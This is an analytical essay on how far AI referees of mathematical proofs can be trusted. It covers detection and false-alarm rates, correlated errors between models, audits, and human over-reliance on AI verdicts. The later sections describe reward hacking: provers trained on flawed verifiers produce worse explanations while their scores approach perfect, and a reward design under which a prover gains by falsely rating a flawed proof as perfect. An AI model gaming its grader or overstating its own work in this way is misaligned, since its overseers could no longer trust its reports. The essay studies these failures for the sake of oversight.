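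Toda still thinks that a competent person with a frontier model will usually do better than the current referees in economic theory, because he believes few of them read proofs. As far as he could tell, none of the ten referees and advisers who evaluated his paper with Stachurski had read the proofs. He is not neutral about his own referees, but a model that reads a proof badly may well find more errors than a person who doesn't read it.

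### Scores inflated by published corrections

All the tests built on known errors share a weakness. Once someone publishes the correction to an error, it can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then identify the error by reproducing the correction instead of checking the proof.

Suppose a model remembers the corrections for a share m of the test errors and finds a share r of the others by reading. Its score will be

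m + (1 − m)r

If a model scores 77 per cent and has memorised 30 per cent of the corrections, it finds 67 per cent of the remaining errors. If it has memorised half of the corrections, it finds 54 per cent of the remaining errors. Only the rate for errors it has not memorised matters for a newly submitted paper.

ChatGPT may have recalled published corrections in Toda's test, since it succeeded on the three papers with older corrections and failed on Tirole's, which had the most recent. But Tirole's error may be harder to find, and recall can't explain all the results, since Claude and Gemini missed errors whose corrections had been public for years. Toda switched off web search and the chatbot's memory for ChatGPT's run on Tirole's paper. He is fairly confident that ChatGPT constructed its counterexample instead of recalling the published one, because the two differ. However, they are similar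 in an important respect, and a working paper containing the published counterexample had been online since July 2025.

Models may also have seen the corrections in MathErrataBench during training, because arXiv keeps every corrected version of a paper public. Comparing a model's scores on papers corrected before and after its training data ends would help show how much of its score comes from memory. The test would still include only errors that somebody had noticed, which are probably easier to find than unnoticed ones.

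### A search through arXiv

If AI readers were reliable, they could estimate how much of the mathematical literature is wrong. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, attempted this with a system he built using GPT-5 and Claude. The system appears to write its own proof of a paper's claims and compare it with the paper's proof.

| Field | Papers | Errors reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview (partial) | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
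| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology (partial) | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

These numbers don't fit the rest of the paper. The abstract says category theory has the lowest rate, 6.1 per cent, right after giving 3.6 per cent for geometric topology. Perhaps Rivin meant the lowest among the fields he had finished, but elsewhere the paper twice gives category theory's rate as 0 per cent. The abstract mentions over 37,000 papers and the conclusion over 65,000, while the table adds up to 48,996. Another table recommends journals for 13,198 papers in geometric topology, a field in which the system had checked only 446 papers for errors.

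The more serious problem is that Rivin doesn't say how many of the 4,917 reported errors a person confirmed. Those reports amount to 10 per cent of the papers in the table. A reader with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent would flag that many papers even if none of them contained an error. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) had experts check 316 errors that a model had reported in papers about AI, and they confirmed 263 (83.2 per cent). That figure doesn't carry over to mathematics, but Rivin's estimates need the same kind of figure.

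Rivin's examples don't inspire confidence either. The paper lists seven works by Leonhard Euler that contain errors. Four have the verdict "both wrong", meaning that the system's own mathematics failed too. In one of the four, the system's counterexample is based on the powers x⁰, x¹, x³, x⁴, x⁶, x⁷ and so on, but its claim that the gaps between the exponents are unbounded is false, because they alternate between 1 and 2.

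Some of the reported errors are surely real, but the rates are very poor estimates of how often mathematicians are wrong, and the 10 per cent does not support the similar share of incorrect results in Bergman's reviews. Rivin himself later complained, in a May 2026 blog post, that frontier models silently fill in the blanks in badly posed problems and then answer with confidence. A model that does this will also overlook gaps in proofs.

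### Thirty experts and 39 AI proofs

Expert judgement is the usual standard for testing an AI reader, so it matters how well experts can judge proofs written by AI. The best evidence comes from the second round of First Proof, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch*. They collected ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, each with a known human proof of at most eight pages. Four publicly available AI systems had 24 hours to solve them. A technical fault stopped one system from producing a solution to one problem, which left 39 solutions.

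About 30 specialists graded the solutions at a meeting at Harvard in June. The solutions had animal names, so the referees didn't know which system had written which. Two or three referees read each solution.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
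| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two systems were built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had technical faults. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. One solution, to a problem about random heat flow, was new and proved slightly more than the human solution.

The 17 solutions in the first two columns were not always easy to approve. One referee accepted a proof as essentially flawless but called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because the technical arguments were tangled together and unexplained. Another solution used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Solutions often explained trivial facts at length but covered the hardest step only briefly, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments".

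False citations were harder to deal with. Going by the editors' summaries, seven of the 19 rejected solutions relied at a crucial point on a source that did not contain what they needed. One quoted a theorem that was practically the same as the problem, citing an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. In another, ChatGPT cited a result as true for every starting point when it holds only for almost every one, and this difference was the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake.

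Experts also had trouble deciding how much a gap should count against a solution. One solution relied on a key "fact" that turned out not to be in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it. For a solution to another problem, a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix everything.

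The referees worked under easier conditions than normal. The solutions were at most 12 pages long, somebody already knew the answer to each problem, and the referees could ask each other questions. Even so, thirty people working for two days is 60 days of expert work, or about a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT had produced its ten solutions for $117. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". First Proof shows that experts can grade these solutions, but not how often they grade them wrongly, because nobody had an independent way to check their verdicts.

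### Which errors AI readers catch

The K2 Team sorted its 717 defects by kind and worked out how often the average model found each.

| Kind of defect | Number | Found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated condition | 173 | 44% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Surrounding text claims too much | 131 | 35% |
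| Other false statement | 35 | 32% |

Models do best when they can test a claim by calculating. In one of the theorems, for example, the error was supposed to shrink like the fourth power of the step size, but expanding the formula gives only the third power. Toda also found that models were excellent at algebra and at following an argument once he had pointed to it. According to the commentator abvx, the mistakes that AI helped find in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with short answers, were largely lost signs and off-by-one counts. These examples all fit the pattern, but none of them gives a detection rate for sign errors.

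A published audit of one of OpenAI's ten August results found a reversed condition in the written proof. The theorem, as MathWorld explains, concerns games for two players who may share entangled quantum particles. If they cannot be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning n copies at once falls exponentially as n grows. The reversed condition makes that step of the proof wrong as written, but doesn't by itself make the theorem false. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised the results in Lean afterwards. Lean checked only the formal version, so it could not have caught a mistake in the prose.

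AI models appear to miss many misquoted lemmas, even though a reader only has to compare two statements to catch one. The average model found fewer than half of the missing or violated conditions. Plain GPT-5.4 accepted invalid proofs because it did not check the outside theorems they used. First Proof's three academic systems tried to check their own citations but still missed many bad ones. An AI reader has to open the cited paper, which takes extra time and isn't always possible.

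Errors are also hard to catch when everything around them is correct. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that every step after a false claim can be valid given that claim, so nothing looks wrong on the surface. Of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in *AdvancedMathBench*, only about 10 per cent had a mistaken overall strategy, such as proving the wrong thing. Nearly all the rest had faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure. These proportions may partly reflect how common each kind of error was in the test.

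Some of these findings no longer hold for the newest models. The average model found 35 per cent of the exaggerated claims in the surrounding text, but GPT-6 Astra found 74 per cent, nearly as high as its 79 per cent for formal results. It also found far more defects than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any OpenAI model that Toda, First Proof or the two proof-grading studies used. Toda's conclusion that AI cannot find a deep error by itself therefore applies to the models of June 2026, and o3's 21 per cent is now only of historical interest. The newer results don't show how many false alarms the best models raise. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in July, and MathErrataBench has no comparable figure for Astra.

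## What an AI referee's approval is worth

To judge how far to trust an approved proof, an editor needs to know both the referee's detection rate and the share of submissions that are correct. Even a poor referee's approvals are mostly right when nearly every submission is correct, but a good referee will still approve many bad proofs if nearly all submissions are wrong.

### From detection rate to chance of error

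Let p be the share of submitted proofs that are wrong, d the referee's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. Out of all submissions, the referee approves a share p(1 − d) that are wrong and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) that are correct. The chance that an approved proof is wrong is therefore

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A hypothetical AI referee rejects 70 per cent of wrong proofs (d = 0.7) and 10 per cent of correct ones (f = 0.1). If 100 of 1,000 proofs are wrong (p = 0.1), it approves 30 wrong proofs and 810 correct ones, so 3.6 per cent of its approvals are wrong. If 500 are wrong (p = 0.5), it approves 150 wrong proofs and 450 correct ones, so 25 per cent of its approvals are wrong. An editor who learned to trust it on careful authors' papers would be badly misled if later submissions contained many more wrong proofs.

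*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that checks its own answers in ordinary prose. The team gave it 700 problems from a database of Paul Erdős's questions, all listed as open, and it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these and found 137 (68.5 per cent) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. The other 13 correctly answered the question he meant.

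Aletheia's checking was not especially bad. If the other 488 attempts were all wrong, it caught 488 of 625 wrong answers, or 78 per cent, which is better than the invented referee's rate. But most attempts on open problems fail, so p was about 0.9. The run dates from December 2025. Newer models would do better, though people will also give them harder problems.

### Adding a second referee

An editor could bring in a second AI referee with the same rates and accept only what both approve. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a wrong proof 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both approve a correct one 81 per cent of the time. With p = 0.1, the chance that an accepted proof is wrong falls from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. False alarms also become more common, since at least one referee now flags 19 per cent of the correct proofs. If the two referees always agree, the chance that an accepted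 proof is wrong stays at 3.6 per cent.

Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. For two referees that each miss a share m of wrong proofs, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The table applies this to the invented referees, assuming that their false alarms have the same correlation as their misses.

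| Correlation ρ | Wrong proofs both approve | Accepted proofs that are wrong, p = 0.1 | Accepted proofs that are wrong, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 0.56 | 21% | 2.6% | 19% |
| 1 | 30% | 3.6% | 25% |

### How far language models share errors

Two papers made it hard to assume that the correlation between models' errors is near zero. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Harder questions explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among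 the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

So as models improve they make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

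k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and adding more of the same kind could never take the figure past 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

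The correlation of 0.56 in the table comes from stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Choosing referees from different companies seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues paired open models from different families and found that the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. On another measure that share rose slightly. A referee that makes different mistakes is also of limited use if it makes many of them. Hossain and colleagues made the errors in a panel of strong models much more independent by adding weaker models, but the mixed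 panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5 per cent) than that of the three strong models alone (93.3 per cent).

None of these experiments used mathematical proofs. The evidence on proofs is thinner but points the same way. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open problems. The system first used one model as both prover and verifier, in separate calls. The verifier often missed subtle flaws in proofs the same model had written, so *QED* redesigned the system to make verification more independent. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, plain AI readers approved the same invalid proofs every time the check was repeated.

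There is also evidence that different AI readers complement each other. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and all eleven together caught 93, so a second opinion was worth having. But if the systems' misses had been independent, any given error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping all eleven, and seven escaped. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted something that a reader needed. The systems also produced 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, and nobody checked how many were false alarms.

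### Results that rest on many approved lemmas

A 3.6 per cent risk may be tolerable for a single theorem that nobody uses. It grows quickly when authors build on approved work. If a result rests on 20 approved lemmas, each with a 3.6 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.036)²⁰ ≈ 52 per cent

This assumes that the lemmas fail independently. If the errors cluster (because, say, all 20 lemmas use the same misquoted theorem), the chance of at least one error is lower, but several lemmas will tend to fail together. Either way, an average of 0.72 of the 20 lemmas are wrong. One wrong lemma doesn't necessarily invalidate the result, as Voevodsky found when a weaker lemma turned out to be enough, but someone has to find the error before anyone can fix it. To keep the chance of any wrong lemma below 5 per cent, each lemma would need a risk of about 0.26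 per cent, 14 times lower than with the invented referee.

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He would not rely on it, because he could not tell which paper was wrong without reading all 100, and after a day of reading correct papers he might still miss the mistake. With human authors he can use other signals, such as how well a paper handles awkward cases, but 100 papers from one source all look equally trustworthy. He would much rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he could read the formal statements himself.

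He calculates even worse odds for long arguments. A process that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 0.004 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting 1,000 independent steps right.

Kontorovich goes too far in concluding that for mathematics "a non-zero error rate creates an unusable tool", even at 99.999 per cent accuracy. At that accuracy, a result that rests on 20 papers would have a 0.02 per cent chance of resting on a wrong one, and mathematicians already use a literature with a far higher error rate. His objection is much stronger at 99 per cent, where the system would publish 365 wrong papers a year and a paper that relied on ten others would have a 10 per cent chance of relying on a wrong one.

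### Auditing a sample

An overseer doesn't have to read everything to find out how good a referee is. The most direct method is to pick approved proofs at random and have experts check them thoroughly. Suppose that a share q of all approved proofs is wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen ones all turn out to be correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is large enough to push this below 5 per cent, a clean audit would be a surprising stroke of luck, so the overseer can rule out that value of q with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

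q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

| Proofs audited, no errors found | Upper bound on the share wrong | Expert time at 9 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 270 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 900 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 2,700 hours |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 10,800 hours |

A journal could do the work required for the first row. The last row is roughly what an author would need before relying on 20 approved lemmas together, but it would take about six people a full year, which would be more work than formalising the lemmas.

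The bound also assumes that the experts recognise every wrong proof in the sample. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. That rate is plausible, since the editors whom Geist and colleagues surveyed guessed that about half of referees check correctness well. The result also holds only for the referee and the kind of submission that the experts sampled. A new audit is needed when the model is updated or when authors' behaviour changes, as it may if they learn what the referee lets through.

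Auditing approvals gives the chance that an approved proof is wrong, which is the figure most readers need. To estimate the detection rate, d, the overseer must also audit a sample of the flagged proofs. In the first example, the referee approved 840 proofs and flagged 160. If audits find that 3.6 per cent of the approved proofs and 44 per cent of the flagged ones are wrong, the referee approved about 30 wrong proofs and caught about 70, so d is about 70 per cent.

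Formalising a random sample of approved papers would be a useful second kind of audit, because a proof assistant's kernel is unlikely to make the same mistakes as an AI reader. If the agent formalising a paper gets stuck on a step, experts can check that step first. The agent would have to record every repair it made, because otherwise it could fix an error in the paper and the audit would miss it. Papers in subjects that Mathlib barely covers would also drop out of the sample, and those papers might contain more mistakes.

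Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that needs no experts. They show a model a claim and its opposite on separate occasions, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. For some pairs of models, up to 37 per cent of the claims both accepted were false, and contradictions alone established a figure of at least 11 per cent. An editor could look for bad referees this way, using lemmas and their negations. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so passing the test doesn't show that a referee is good.

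### Planted errors

Overseers can also measure the referee's detection rate by inserting known errors into papers and counting how many it finds. This takes little effort, and they can check for false alarms by giving the referee unmodified copies. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes such a test for papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The AI reviewers see four versions of each paper, one clean and three with planted errors. Together, the three altered versions contain a subtle, a clear and a blatant error of each of four types: mathematics, numerics, citations and general issues.

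Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. Someone who alters one sentence usually leaves the rest of the paper as it was, so the new sentence contradicts its surroundings. An author who makes an honest mistake believes it and writes everything afterwards to agree with it. Natural errors are also the ones that the author, and perhaps a referee, missed on reading the paper, whereas planted errors haven't been through any such check. Litvak had to throw away his first set of planted errors because the models found them too easily. He made the later set harder, partly by deleting text, but he does not know how closely it resembles the errors that psychologists make.

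Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the same review systems on planted and real errors. They had a language model write contradictions into 257 papers from AI conferences, and they also used papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of an error. Their own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found over 70 per cent of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On the withdrawn papers it found 16 per cent of the errors, or 26 per cent if a similar complaint counted as a match. The three other systems also did worse on the real errors. People who read 50 of the planted passages thought 34 per cent did not fit well with the sentences around them.

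The gap between 70 and 26 per cent is not all due to planting. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine-learning papers. Some withdrawal notices were also too vague to show whether a review had found the same problem. But even a smaller gap would matter a great deal. If the invented referee caught 70 per cent of planted errors but only 26 per cent of natural ones, the chance that an approved proof is wrong would be 8.4 per cent at p = 0.1, not 3.6.

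### Using approval to save experts' time

An AI referee with mediocre rates can still be useful if approval only means that an expert should now read the proof. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, work out what such a referee should aim for. When correct solutions are rare, losing one is costly, so they fix a limit on the false alarm rate, such as 5 per cent, and try to get the highest detection rate within it. The number of solutions that experts must read for each correct one they find is

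1 + p(1 − d) / [(1 − p)(1 − f)]

which is 1 divided by the share of approved solutions that are correct.

Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, separates looking for errors from judging them, because they reason that it's easier to judge a specific suspected error than to find one in pages of argument. The first step splits the solution into smaller and smaller pieces and lists everything that might be wrong with each piece or with the whole. The second step takes one suspected error at a time, together with the full solution, and asks a model 16 times whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if a large enough share of the answers is yes for any one suspected error.

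The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, all with gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model. A zero means that no setting met this limit, so the referee had to pass everything.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
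| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second step | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Compared with voting, OSVerify cut the number of wrong solutions that experts would have to read by 46 per cent on average, or 57 per cent with the trained version. Voting used up to 64 verdicts on the whole solution, but adding more stopped helping after a few dozen. More votes give a better estimate of the model's usual verdict, but they can't correct that verdict if it is wrong.

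If one solution in 20 is correct, then at the rates for the First Proof problems, experts using voting would read 13.8 approved solutions for each correct one they find. OSVerify reduces this to 9.4, and the trained version to 8.5. This is a real saving, but nearly nine in ten approved solutions would still be wrong. Anyone who accepted every approved solution would be far worse off than the invented editor at the start.

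These results rest on some convenient assumptions. The problems had known solutions, so the researchers could tell which attempts were correct. They used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, but a strong model may fail in other ways on a research problem. For the main results, they chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions they evaluated on. In practice, an overseer has to set it in advance using correct proofs, which are scarce in this setting. By the 3/n rule, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent takes about 60 correct proofs with no false alarms.

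With stronger models, OSVerify also did well outside the benchmarks. It found mistakes, which experts confirmed, in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, though the main conclusions survived revision. In a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had missed. This is only one case, but it suggests that changing how a model searches can uncover mistakes that repeating the same request does not. Nie and colleagues do not report how many false alarms these reviews produced.

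### When people stop looking

I have assumed so far that the AI referee's approval doesn't affect how carefully other people read a proof. In practice, someone who knows that an AI referee has approved a proof may read it less carefully, in which case the proof gets less human checking than it would have without the AI referee.

An AI referee's approval can do harm if it makes human referees less careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a human referee working alone would catch half of all wrong proofs, but catches only 20 per cent of those an AI referee has already approved. If the AI detects 70 per cent of wrong proofs, the two together miss 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8), compared with 50 per cent for the human alone. If it detects only 30 per cent, they miss 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8), and the journal would do better without the AI. An editor who relies on an inflated detection rate from planted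 errors could easily end up in the second situation without noticing.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured how people respond to automated verdicts when checking facts. Participants recruited online judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and the study concentrated on 280 sentences about which its AI checker was unsure. Participants who saw the checker's verdict and reasoning did better than unaided people when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only the search results and quotations that the checker had found worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the checker was right, and did not fall where it was wrong.

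Not every experiment finds harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two best candidate answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but made no significant difference on questions it had answered incorrectly. So the candidate answers did not significantly help participants catch the model's mistakes.

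Psychologists who study factory inspection describe a related problem called social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) defines it as putting less effort into a task as part of a team than one would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews earlier experiments on people who work with a partner. Loafing is more likely when the partner performs well, but researchers did not find it with moderately reliable partners, and a poor partner can make people try harder. If mathematicians behave the same way, they will put in the least effort when working with the best AI referees, whose remaining errors are also the hardest to find.

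Expert referees may be more stubborn than people recruited online, and nobody in these studies was checking a proof. The easiest precaution is to have human referees write down their own verdict before they see the AI referee's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which committing to an answer first reduced over-reliance. An editor could also pass on the passages an AI reader flags and leave out its overall verdict, much as Jain and colleagues showed participants only the evidence. The evidence helped at first, but once participants had more practice it no longer did, and seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than working unaided.

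## When the author is trained to satisfy the referee

An audit of an AI referee measures how often it catches wrong proofs among ordinary submissions. But AI developers also use AI referees before submission, to pick the best of an AI author's many attempts or to train the author. The wrong proofs that then reach an editor have already satisfied a referee, so the audit's detection rate no longer applies to them.

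### Ten attempts at one problem

Suppose the referee approves 30 per cent of wrong proofs and 90 per cent of correct ones, like the invented referee used earlier. An AI author that can't solve a problem writes ten different wrong proofs and submits one that the referee approves. If the referee's mistakes on the ten proofs are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

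The referee still catches 70 per cent of the wrong proofs it reads, but it now stops the author on only 3 per cent of the problems the author can't solve.

The table extends this to 1,000 problems. The author solves half of them on every attempt and never solves the other half.

| Attempts per problem | Wrong proofs submitted | Correct proofs submitted | Submitted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
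| 1 | 150 | 450 | 25% |
| 2 | 255 | 495 | 34% |
| 5 | 416 | 500 | 45% |
| 10 | 486 | 500 | 49% |

After ten attempts, the referee's approval is almost no evidence that a proof is correct, since half of the problems were beyond the author. The referee would have to catch 96.5 per cent of wrong proofs on each attempt to keep the chance of a wrong proof getting through in ten attempts at 30 per cent.

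Real attempts often share a flaw, so the true figure is usually lower than the formula gives. An editor also rarely knows how many attempts there were. Human authors can try several journals too, but each try takes them months.

Selection is useful when the referee is good. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared graders by having each choose the best of 16 proofs. The chosen proofs averaged 2.48 out of 7 with a simple yes-or-no grader, 4.14 with the paper's own ProofGrader, and 4.62 when chosen using human marks.

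An author can also revise one proof repeatedly in response to a referee's criticisms. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes how this can produce a flawed proof that the grading model rates as largely or completely correct. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because the author has been revising to answer that particular grader's complaints. It also warns against treating a rising grade as progress. A grader that can't solve the problem may be unable to tell a small gap from a fatal one, and it may mark down a promising new idea because the idea exposes new difficulties.

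### Training on a flawed score

Reinforcement learning goes further than selection. A model called the prover writes many answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes the prover more likely to write high-scoring answers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately simple task to separate the verifier's score from the truth. A model has to replace six digits with pairs of digits from a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. It never rejects a correct answer, so its false alarm rate is zero. But it gives the same reward to an answer that is right only at the end, so the reward does not favor fully correct answers.

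Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured what such training does to a small language model. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which reasons mattered in each case. This let the researchers train the model on a flawed score while tracking the true one.

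| What the training rewarded | True score before | True score after | Flawed score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.731 | 0.871 | – |
| First over-generous verifier | 0.731 | 0.667 | 0.940 |
| Second over-generous verifier | 0.731 | 0.692 | 0.974 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.731 | 0.714 | 1.000 |

With both over-generous verifiers, the explanations got worse while their scores rose to nearly perfect. Someone who saw only the last column would have thought training was going very well. The verifier that checked only the decision did less damage, but the model learned almost nothing from it. Nearly every answer got full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

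Some flawed verifiers did no harm, because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict the outcome before training by measuring how often a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The first over-generous verifier did so about 21 per cent of the time. The size of the damage varied between models and training set-ups, and none of the explanations were mathematical proofs. Still, anyone planning to train a prover would learn more from this ranking test than from a detection rate.

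### How DeepSeek trained a prover and its verifier

The Chinese company DeepSeek has trained a model to write mathematical proofs on an AI referee's grades. Earlier training mostly rewarded a correct final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and that a theorem often has no final answer to compare. They trained the system in five steps:

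1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two grades.
3. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the verifier's criticisms were real and justified its grade.
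4. They trained the verifier again, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's score.
5. They trained a prover, using the verifier's grade as the reward.

The meta-verifier was necessary because a verifier trained only on grades could get full marks for inventing a fault in a proof that was wrong for some other reason. Once the reward also depended on whether its criticisms were valid, their average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed just as accurate. However, the meta-verifier that scored this improvement had also supplied part of the reward, so the figure is open to the same doubt as the last column of the table above.

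The prover also had to assess its own work. Without this training, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Its reward was

0.76 × (verifier's grade) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second part depends on how close the prover's own grade is to the verifier's, and on the meta-verifier's opinion of the prover's reasons.

| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Highest possible reward |
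|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover therefore does better by admitting a flaw that the verifier has found. The incentive reverses if the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, because the prover then gets 0.76 for honestly grading itself 0 but up to 1.00 for claiming that the proof is perfect.

As the prover improved, people took longer to grade its proofs, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading too. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every criticism. A proof got a low grade if enough criticisms held up and a 1 if none did. In uncertain cases, the researchers discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. This procedure completely replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training. In spot checks, the automated grades agreed well with experts' grades.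 These checks are important because if every examination misses an error, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to approve proofs like it.

For the hardest problems, the finished system wrote 64 proofs, examined each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 examinations, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These human grades are much better evidence than the verifier's own scores. They show that training on a verifier can produce a strong prover, at least on problems with known solutions that experts can grade.

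### A wrong proof that passed 24 times

NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 IMO largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but left out the part for self-assessment. It used three versions of the company's Nemotron model and scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test of the entry's verifiers on 300 proofs from practice problems. For each rule in the table, one or two of these models judged every proof eight times. The researchers used a jury of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to decide which proofs were correct.

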